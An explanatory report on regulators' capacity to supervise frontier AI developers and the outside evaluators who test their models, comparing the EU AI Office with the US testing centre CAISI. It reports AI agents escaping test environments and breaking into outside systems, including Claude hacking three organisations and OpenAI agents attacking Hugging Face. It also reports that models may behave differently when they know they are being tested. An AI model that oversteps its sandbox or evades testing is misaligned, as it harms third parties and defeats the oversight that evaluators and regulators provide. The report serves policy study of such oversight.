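# Regulators' capacity to oversee frontier AI developers and the evaluators who test their models

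## What an AI evaluation market is and what supervising it involves

Frontier developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, a company's staff test whether it could help someone do things like make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The company may also invite outsiders to test it. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Conrad Stosz, who chairs a group of outside testers called the AI Evaluator Forum, said the results are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models, but that nobody can easily tell whether the tests are sufficient. Governments in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom also have an interest in this evidence, and therefore in whether any public authority can check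 the tests and the testers.

### Evaluations, audits and the people who do them

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or whether its safeguards work. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of ten governments and their testing institutes, sorts evaluations roughly as follows. Capability evaluations measure performance on set tasks, such as answering graduate-level science questions. Propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving its user. In red-teaming, testers try to get past the safeguards. Agentic evaluations give the model tools and a long task to complete. Human uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only internet search.

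In an audit, an outside party checks whether a developer meets a stated standard, such as a law or the developer's own safety framework (its published rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the auditor as examining an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. An auditor may therefore spend more time on incident logs and staff interviews than on the model, and may use evaluations as only part of the evidence. People in the field often don't distinguish between "audit" and "evaluation", and Bogen (2025) warned in *Assessing AI* that this would make the words meaningless.

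Two reports from 2026 show the difference between an evaluation and an audit. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes an evaluation, in which the biosecurity nonprofit gave an OpenAI model knowledge tests and practical tasks. A version without the usual safeguards found a way past certain systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA, though a malicious actor would find the method inconvenient. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is closer to an audit. METR, another nonprofit, read Anthropic's written argument that its models posed very low catastrophic risk from automating research, looked at non-public material behind it, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) published its review of the text as first received and a second review covering Anthropic's expected revisions, with an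 appendix on the differences between the two.

Developers do much of the testing themselves. Governments also have their own testers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The US Commerce Department has the smaller Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Private evaluators, mostly nonprofits, do the rest. Brundage and colleagues put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research, which specialises in deception, at 15 to 20. They guessed that the nonprofits and government institutes together employed only a few hundred full-time specialists on frontier AI at the end of 2025.

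The evaluation market consists of these suppliers, the developers and governments that commission their work, and the terms on which they deal. The market is unusual because money often does not change hands. METR takes no payment from AI companies but gets free use of their models, while SecureBio asks developers to cover its costs in some engagements and declines payment in others. SecureBio also belongs to a consortium that won a European Commission tender for three years of work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, so it both tests models for AI companies and builds tests for the Commission, which supervises them.

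### One release, from first test to published report

Take an invented developer, Tarn, which has just finished training a model called Tarn 4.

Tarn's safety framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promises certain safeguards before release if the model reaches them. Its staff first measure what the model can do, then test whether the safeguards hold. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an industry account from the Frontier Model Forum, describes this two-stage pattern as usual. Real thresholds can be quite specific. One of the two conditions that OpenAI set for "Critical" cyber capability is that a model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against its conditions with automated benchmarks and expert assessments. Astra met the threshold, and OpenAI responded with stricter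 isolation, monitoring of the model's full reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. Like Tarn, OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests, judged the results and chose the response itself.

Next Tarn approaches a private evaluator. No American law in force requires it to, and its own framework probably lets it skip this step. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes leading developers promising outside tests "as appropriate" or "when available and feasible". The evaluator accesses Tarn 4 through an external interface. It also asks for a version without safety training, to see what the model could do if someone defeated the safeguards. The evaluator chooses the methods, but Tarn largely sets the timetable. NPR reported that SecureBio had four business days with Astra. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard,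 AEF-1, at least twenty are often necessary.

Tarn also sends the model to a government institute, which tests it at public expense and reports back to the company. Brundage and colleagues credit two such institutes, AISI and CAISI, with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But if Tarn disagrees with the institute, the institute cannot order it to act.

Tarn then publishes a "system card", a report on the model that usually summarises the test results and may or may not name the outside evaluators. The evaluator may also publish its own account. Under SecureBio's terms, the developer sees the report first and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable results. SecureBio tells readers if a redaction affects its conclusions. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a more restrictive contract,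 which can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

| Step | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Who sees the results | Who can act on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | Tarn | Tarn | Tarn's staff and management | Tarn, which can add safeguards, delay or release |
| Private outside test | Tarn, if the evaluator agrees | Tarn or the evaluator's donors | Tarn and the evaluator | Tarn; the evaluator can advise and perhaps publish |
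| Government institute's test | Tarn and the institute, by agreement | Taxpayers | Tarn and the institute | Tarn; the institute can advise |
| Published reports | Tarn for the system card; the evaluator for its own report | Each publisher | Anyone, after redactions | Customers, insurers and legislators; a regulator, if one has the power |

Tarn appears in the last column of every row until the reports are published, and by then the model is usually on sale. An evaluator who thinks the launch is a mistake has few places to take that concern. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators working inside a company report serious findings to a named senior employee, then to the board, and to a government body if those steps fail. The last step depends on a government body that can understand the finding and act on it.

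### Why such a market may need supervision

A client that chooses its own evaluator may pick a lenient one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this risk with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and a bank that missed the top grade at one agency could go to another. Risky securities received top ratings, and investors relied on those ratings. Economists have since studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat to measure the effect of letting clients choose and pay their auditors.

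The comparison only partly fits today's AI evaluators, since many of them are funded by donations. But they still need developers to give them access to the next model. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with developers. Developers can also influence who does the assessing. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the outside teams assessing it. Even so, METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report does not suggest a captured reviewer. A nonprofit whose donors and staff care about catastrophic risk could damage its reputation by being too lenient. It is less clear how well concern for reputation would restrain a large commercial firm with many other services to sell.

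Leniency matters more because outsiders can't easily spot it. A clean result may mean that the model is harmless or that the test was weak. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in five has a dangerous ability. A thorough evaluator detects it nine times in ten, a careless one three times in ten, and neither raises false alarms. The thorough evaluator clears 82% of all models: the 80% that are safe, plus 2% that are dangerous. So a model it has cleared is dangerous with probability 0.02/0.82, or about 2%. The careless evaluator clears 94%, and a model it has cleared is dangerous with probability 0.14/0.94, or about 15%. Yet the two clean reports may read exactly alike. A developer in a hurry will also find the careless evaluator more pleasant to deal with, even if nobody at the company thinks of this as shopping around.

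In practice nobody knows the detection rates. They depend on how hard the testers worked to draw out the model's best performance (elicitation) and on details that system cards often omit. Models are also getting better at distinguishing tests from real use, and may behave differently when tested.

Agreed standards would reduce the uncertainty, but few exist. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers only simpler automated tests. It leaves out red-teaming, agentic evaluations, propensity evaluations, uplift studies and the interpretation of results, which together make up most of what a regulator would want to know about a frontier model. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of a discussion among evaluators said it was still unsettled what to prioritise, what to share and how flexible a report template should be. AEF-1 covers access,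 conflicts of interest and control of the write-up, but evaluators adopt it voluntarily, and it cannot make a developer grant more time. Kalkar and colleagues find no criteria or institutions for certifying the competence of AI evaluators.

All this could be an argument for waiting, since rules written now might lock in immature methods. Kalkar and colleagues would start with what an overseer can already verify, such as expertise and documented quality control, and add requirements as methods prove reliable. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can build and keep enough expertise to do most of the auditing, and prefer private auditors under public oversight. That arrangement reduces the number of specialists the state needs, but the state still needs some who can tell thorough evaluators from careless ones.

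### Two jobs, and two kinds of public body

Supervising developers means finding out whether a company ran the tests it promised, reported the results honestly and acted on them. The supervisor needs the company's records and some way to make it change what it does. Supervising evaluators means finding out whether the evaluator was competent, free of conflicts and as thorough as its report implies. The supervisor needs the evaluator's working papers, the skill to repeat a sample of the tests, and the authority to bar bad evaluators from the work. In American company auditing, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does this second job by inspecting the work of audit firms, but almost nothing like it exists for AI.

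Overseeing only developers or only evaluators is not enough. A regulator that oversees developers but takes evaluators' reports on trust doesn't know how often those evaluators detect problems. Licensing excellent evaluators achieves little if developers can decline to hire them or hire them for only four days. Kalkar and colleagues want separate bodies to do the two jobs, and they want the body that oversees evaluators to run no evaluations of its own. They say findings should be "evidence, not verdicts", meaning that the evaluator reports and a regulator or court decides what follows.

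Whichever job it does, a regulator can compel developers to give it access. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a model through its interface and by further technical means, including source code. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, a draft of the detailed rules extends this to the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and to every level of access the developer gives its own employees. A testing institute such as AISI or CAISI needs the developer's consent. Voluntary access can be extensive. Brundage and colleagues note that some developers have shown government institutes internal documents and the model's written reasoning, which most private evaluators never see. But a developer can withdraw its consent, and developers with the most to hide have the most reason to do so.

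Legal power and technical command do not always go together either. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who designed the tests and who ran the models in three joint testing exercises by the international network. It classes the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, as running tests that others had designed. Kenya's institute wrote tasks and translated data for a 2025 exercise, but there is no record of it running a model.

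### Five points of comparison

Five things decide how much a public body can do in this market, and they serve to compare the European, American and British cases.

Specialist staff matter most, because the other four are of little use without people who can spot what is wrong with an evaluation. The relevant number is how many staff could run or repeat a frontier test themselves, which is usually far smaller than an agency's headcount.

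Regulators need money to pay those people and to buy computing power for tests. The source and security of the funding matter as well as the amount, because a body that depends on a yearly political decision plans differently from one funded by a fixed levy on industry. Regulators can also pay for outside expertise, as the Commission did through its tender, but the contractor brings its ties to developers.

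Evaluators need different levels of access for different work. They can test a finished model by querying it through an external interface, but to audit a company they need to inspect the model's weights, training records and incident logs, and speak to the staff who made it.

The power to compel and punish includes demanding documents, ordering that a model be fixed or withdrawn, and imposing fines large enough to matter to a very rich company. Legal powers count for less if the regulator lacks the staff to build a case or has never used them.

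Oversight has to be independent of both the AI industry and politicians. Independence from the industry is difficult partly because most people who understand frontier models have worked with one another. Robin Bloomfield, a safety engineer who has worked on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that anyone with the expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies. Ministers can exert pressure by cutting a budget, replacing a director or signalling that a finding is unwelcome. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a body outside government might avoid both those pressures and public-sector salary caps. It would then need another source of funding, and the obvious candidates are the companies whose models are being tested.

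## The EU AI Office, with broad legal powers and a small technical staff

The EU AI Office has some of the widest legal powers of any public body that oversees frontier AI. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises providers of what the AI Act calls general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can be used for many different tasks. The Act classes the most capable of these as posing "systemic risk", and Article 55 requires their providers to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since August 2025. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explained that the Office could only engage with companies informally for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to compel them. It has no comparable power over the evaluators those companies hire.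 Only about forty of its staff work on AI safety.

### From an alert to a fine

The Act lists the Office's powers in roughly the order it would use them. Article 90 lets the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 outside experts, send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must give the facts and the Panel's reasons. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which contains the Panel's rules, requires a majority of members to vote for an alert, or 31 when all 60 seats are full. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its other powers or close the alert, though it can also act without an alert.

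Under Article 91, the Commission can also send a provider a request for information (RFI). It can ask for the documents that the Act already requires the provider to keep, and for anything else necessary to assess whether the provider complies. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Panel can ask the Commission to send an RFI if a third of the Panel's members support it, but the Office can refuse.

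Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can do this only if it has found the provider's information insufficient to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, for example after an alert. In an ordinary compliance case, the Office therefore has to read the developer's documents and work out what is missing before it can evaluate the model, and even this step requires people who know what a good evaluation looks like.

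Once the conditions are met, the access can be very deep. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, kept the draft's provisions for access to weights and employee-level access. The Commission can also ask for access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for the means to inspect and change the system's state during a test. It can set a minimum connection speed, so that a provider can't meet the requirement with an interface too slow to use.

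The same regulation lets the Commission require a provider to disable any logging that would record the Commission's tests. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, supported that rule on behalf of the Future of Life Institute. A developer that could read the Commission's queries would learn which abilities concerned the Commission and could prepare the model for the next round of tests.

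The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose them from the Scientific Panel, from a standing list drawn up after an open call, or through ordinary procurement. When it judges their independence, it has to consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contract with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. This flexibility is probably useful, because most organisations with experience of frontier models got it by working with developers. SecureBio, for example, would have a lot to declare, because it has asked developers to cover its costs and has joined a consortium working for the Commission.

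The Actuarial Association of Europe (2026) complained that the draft covered experts' independence and confidentiality in detail but did not elaborate on technical competence. The final text still leaves the selection criteria to each call for experts. The Commission can therefore adjust the criteria as methods change, but the quality of appointed evaluators will depend heavily on who writes the call.

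According to Christoph, if the Office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the provider to comply or reduce the risk and, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can also offer commitments, and the Commission can close the matter by making them legally binding. EU competition authorities settle many cases in a similar way. In an emergency, the 2026 regulation lets the Commission order interim measures without waiting for a full investigation, including keeping a model off the market, if it makes a preliminary finding that the provider broke the law and that serious damage is possible.

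Finally, Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €500 million. Christoph calculates that the limit for Alphabet, Google's parent, would exceed €9 billion. He also gives a lower limit of 1 percent for companies that ignore an RFI or refuse access, but he seems to have confused this with the rules for other AI systems. A lawyers' note republished on Mondaq places the 1 percent tier in Article 99 and applies the full 3 percent to model providers that ignore an RFI or obstruct an evaluation. If the fine for not answering were lower, a company with something serious to hide could save money by refusing to answer.

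Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow time for a reply. The draft gave at least 14 days, which CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, called disproportionately tight. The final text gives at least 21. The provider also gets access to the Commission's file, with limits to protect other companies' secrets.

### What the rules ask of outside evaluators

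Article 55 of the AI Act requires the makers of very capable models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, but does not specify who must carry out the evaluations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, described a stricter rule in November 2026, when she told reporters in Lisbon that the Act obliges these makers to have outside experts test their models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

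The commitment to use outsiders comes from the GPAI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they meet the Act's requirements. Appendix 3.5 of its Safety and Security chapter commits signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a systemic-risk model, in addition to their own staff. A signatory can skip this if the model is similar enough to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, for instance after a public call open for 20 business days. After a failed search, it must count the missing test as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Nonprofits and government institutes have perhaps a few hundred specialists, so a developer could search in good faith and find no evaluator. It could also find none because it offered terms that no serious evaluator would accept, and outsiders would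 find it hard to tell which had happened.

The Code is voluntary, and a company may show compliance by other means (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. Meta had not signed when Christoph wrote in May 2026. Non-signatories can expect more requests for information and more detailed questions.

It is also unclear who counts as a qualified evaluator. The appendix asks for expertise in the relevant risk, experience of evaluating models and adequate information security, which leaves much to judgement. In June 2026 the AI Office invited specialists to a workshop planned for July on how independent and qualified evaluators hired by developers should be. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) describes these requirements as still in development, less than two months before enforcement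 began.

Even when finished, the requirements would not create a licensing system for evaluators. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 all concern the provider of the model, and none of them lets the Office accredit evaluators, demand their working papers or fine them for poor work. Mondaq's account lists inspections of premises and interviews only for certain AI systems under the Office's supervision, not for GPAI models. The Office directly controls only the experts it appoints itself.

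| What the AI Office or Commission can do | To a developer | To an evaluator the developer hired | To an expert the Commission appointed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set entry requirements | Not applicable | Only indirectly, through what it accepts from the developer | Yes, in the call for experts |
| Demand documents | Yes, by RFI | No, it must ask the developer | Yes, for the evaluation the expert carries out |
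| Stop the work | It can restrict or withdraw the model | No | Yes, it can end the appointment if independence or security fails |
| Fine | Yes, up to 3 percent of turnover | No | No |

The Office has some indirect influence over evaluators. If it thinks an outside test was too weak, it can treat the weakness as the developer's failure to evaluate its model properly, which gives the developer a reason to hire a better evaluator next time. But the Office first has to discover the weakness from documents that the developer chose or that the Office knew to ask for. The same evaluator also remains free to do equally poor work for another company.

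One incident in summer 2026 shows the limits of this arrangement. Anthropic's Claude broke into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* attributes the break-ins to a faulty configuration at Irregular, an outside testing partner, that gave the model real internet access instead of a simulation. Virkkunen has said that independent evaluators were among the organisations that lost control of AI agents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Office can ask Anthropic how it chose and supervised Irregular, but these articles give it no power to question Irregular directly.

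When enforcement began, the Office opened a confidential whistleblower channel for people who work with providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An outside tester who thinks a developer has hidden a finding could plausibly use it. Such a channel would be the last step in the escalation route that Charnock and colleagues recommended.

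### Forty safety staff and a panel of sixty

In *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Pisonero Hernández reported in June 2026 on a parliamentary reply in which Virkkunen said the Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 were in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Other counts from before August 2026 range from about 140 to 145 for the whole Office and from 35 to 40 for AI safety. These figures are broadly consistent. The Office totals include staff working on other parts of the Act, on policy and on promoting European AI, and the AI safety counts are what one would expect of a unit that was still hiring.

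The Commission has announced 38 more posts. If all of them went to the safety unit, which seems unlikely, it would have around 80 people, half of the 160 that one think tank estimates GPAI supervision will need by 2030. The Office's workload is also growing, because it now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model and AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines.

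Fewer than 40 people are available to check evaluations. A majority of 40 could be little more than 20, and someone who knows how to break into a network doesn't necessarily know how to design a biological uplift study. The UK's AISI, which has no power to compel anyone, has more than twice as many technical staff. In the reply, Virkkunen also mentioned help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. The parliamentary question followed revelations about Mythos, and European access to the model then depended on Anthropic's offer.

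The Scientific Panel can supply some of the missing expertise. It advises on how to evaluate and classify models, and the European Commission can appoint its members to carry out evaluations. The Commission lists 60 members, mostly academics, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Members serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one of these countries.

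The Panel's members include well-known figures in the field, such as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio; Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*; and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the evaluator Apollo Research. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The rule does not mention contracts between a provider and a member's employer, which would be the usual source of a conflict of interest for someone from an evaluation company. A stricter rule would have deprived the Panel of much of its practical experience of testing frontier models. As a compromise, members' declarations of interest are public.

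The Panel is not a substitute for staff. Members have other jobs, and the Commission pays them only as rapporteurs or contributors on tasks that the AI Office has requested. A member who spends weeks on an alert on the Panel's own initiative is unpaid. Confidentiality also makes alerts harder to issue. When the Panel obtains a developer's documents through a request for information, only the rapporteur and up to two contributors may see them. To issue an alert based on those documents, these three need the votes of 28 colleagues who have not read them.

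The Office has also appointed a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, whose work covers model testing and evaluation. Abate is also listed as a Panel member, a small sign that few people are available to fill these roles.

### The first requests for information

The Office used its new powers within a month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that can't be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests. The spokesman said they had gone to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia.

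The RFIs came in two sets. According to Mondaq, the larger set, on transparency and copyright, went to companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. The other set, on safety and security, covered how providers protect their models, monitor them after release, and use independent external evaluations. Some providers got no safety questions because they were already in close dialogue with the Office, according to Nemko Digital. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but in October Virkkunen told the news agency dpa that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

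The Office's questions to developers about external evaluations are the closest it has come to supervising the evaluation market. If the developers answer candidly, the Office will learn which evaluators they used and perhaps how much time and access those evaluators had. Evaluators and outside researchers cannot easily collect this information across companies. But the answers are self-reported, and the Office has not published them.

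OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission privately about their summer incidents before the news came out, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control and on whether people can still monitor what models are doing. In Lisbon a month later, Virkkunen said the Office had sent both companies specific questions the previous Friday, 6 November, about how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, dates the questions to October. The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek.

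According to ECO, Virkkunen said the Office had to ask because, although it had received incident reports, it lacked an overall picture, the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, and the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. By then, the duty to report serious incidents had applied for more than a year.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Neither company has received a fine. In these two cases the Office has so far used only its Article 91 power to request information.

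### The gap before release

Both sets of incidents happened during testing, and the Act generally does not regulate testing before release. The definition of a GPAI model in Article 3(63), as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. A recital, or explanatory note, quoted by gdpr.blog.hu (2024) repeats the exclusion and adds that the company must comply once it puts the model on the market. So when OpenAI's agents left their test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, any unreleased model among them was arguably not yet a GPAI model under the Act. The Commission wants to know, among other things, which models were involved.

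A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission will not apply the rules during the testing phase, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, thinks the law is unclear on how to treat incidents during development, according to VietnamPlus' *OpenAI và Anthropic phải giải trình về sự cố an ninh mạng*.

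Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could instead be treated as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This looks like the better argument. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell systemic-risk models in Europe, and KultureGeek notes that Article 55 requires such providers to assess and reduce risks from the development of their models as well as from their use. Providers must also notify the Commission when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models, which would make little sense if the Act applied only after launch. The EU AI Act Newsletter similarly reads the Act as covering systemic risks throughout a model's life, including pre-training, the first main phase of training. A defence lawyer would answer that these duties apply to GPAI models, and that the definition excludes unreleased ones. Only a court can settle the question, and none has considered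 it yet.

On the official's reading, the Commission can punish a company after a model escapes, but it has no clear right to inspect the test environment beforehand. A developer also can't easily prepare for duties that begin when its containment fails. The gap particularly affects outside evaluators, who do much of their most useful work in the weeks before release, when a bad result can still change the launch. If the rules don't apply then, the Office learns how good those tests were only afterwards.

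### Dialogue first

The Office prefers dialogue to formal enforcement, even where its powers are clear. In the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and promises that this would not change in August 2026, though the dialogues might intensify. It would use formal powers where dialogue proved insufficient.

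There is a reasonable case for informal dialogue. A unit of forty can't fight several of the world's richest companies at once, and a developer's engineers will explain more in a meeting than its lawyers will in a written reply. The Commission also learned of the July incidents early through informal contact. But this contact did not give Virkkunen the overall picture she wanted, and after a year of dialogue the Commission still needed to send requests for information to more than 30 companies. Christoph worries that if the talks produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the Office does not want a confrontation. He suggests using the binding commitments of Article 93 early and openly, so that the Commission can enforce what providers agree to in a dialogue.

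He compares the Office with the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team opened proceedings against X within months of the Act's rules taking effect in August 2023, though none of its cases led to a fine in the first year. If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic this winter, the AI Office will have moved at about the same speed, with fewer people and evidence that is harder to interpret. Anyone can look at a platform's adverts or its complaint form, but to show that a developer assessed the risk of an escape badly, the Office has to reconstruct what a competent assessment would have found.

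The decisions are also political. Because the Commission imposes the fines itself, the Office avoids the uneven enforcement of Europe's privacy law across 27 national systems. But the Commission also handles the EU's trade relations with the United States, and President Trump has accused it of using its technology laws to target American firms. Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to add to that tension. A finding by the safety unit would therefore have to go through officials who must consider Washington's response. There is no public evidence that this has delayed the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, and Bloomberg's sources gave no reason why the decision might slip to January.

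## The US federal testing centre, which has expertise but cannot compel

CAISI, the American counterpart to the EU AI Office, is a small testing centre with no legal power over developers. The Trump administration gave the former AI Safety Institute this name in June 2025 and told it to concentrate on national security and "adversary" AI systems, according to Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

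### What CAISI does and what a developer can refuse

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It tests American models, often before release, and compares them with Chinese ones. It also works on standards for AI agents and on ways for federal agencies to evaluate AI systems (Edwards, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, 2026).

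CAISI tests American developers' unreleased models under voluntary agreements. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms. CAISI can test models before and after release and do research with the developers. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers "frequently" supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings, so testers can draw on secret government knowledge about weapons, which few private evaluators could do.

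A developer can refuse all of this because no law requires it to sign an agreement. Nothing in NIST's description suggests a penalty for withholding a model or its version without safeguards. The developer can also ignore the results, which NIST hopes will lead to "voluntary product improvements". Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that federal agencies have no legal duty to listen to CAISI either. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the original agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency. Later in May the Commerce Department removed the details of the three new agreements from its website without explanation.

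CAISI doesn't supervise private evaluators. It could repeat some of their tests and could probably tell a thorough evaluation from a careless one, but it has no right to see an evaluator's working papers and cannot bar anyone from the market.

### A small budget and three heads in one year

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI also received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects at federal agencies. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, spreads the loan over fiscal 2025 and 2026, which puts the operating budget at about $15 million a year. Press comparisons with the UK's AISI differ because of the loan. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) counts only the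 appropriation and puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, while Transformer includes the loan and puts it at roughly one-sixth. Fiscal 2026 ended in September, so without new money from Congress, one-eighth is now the relevant figure.

Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and $10 million for fewer than 30, even if CAISI spent nothing on computing power or contractors. CAISI is therefore probably no larger than the AI Office's safety unit. Its staff are well regarded, though, and include Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who previously led alignment work at OpenAI.

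CAISI has had little stable leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, had worked at the Department of Energy and the White House. Fall resigned after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

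### The June order puts the NSA in charge

In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The White House drafted an executive order on government access to such models, but Trump delayed it, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, but some industry officials wanted to cut that to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). On 2 June Trump signed a version that allowed 30 days.

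The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary procedure. Agencies develop classified tests of how well models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners. They get access before the public does, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

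The order states that none of this authorises mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal journal, argued that the administration would in any case have needed an existing statute, or a new one from Congress, to impose licensing lawfully.

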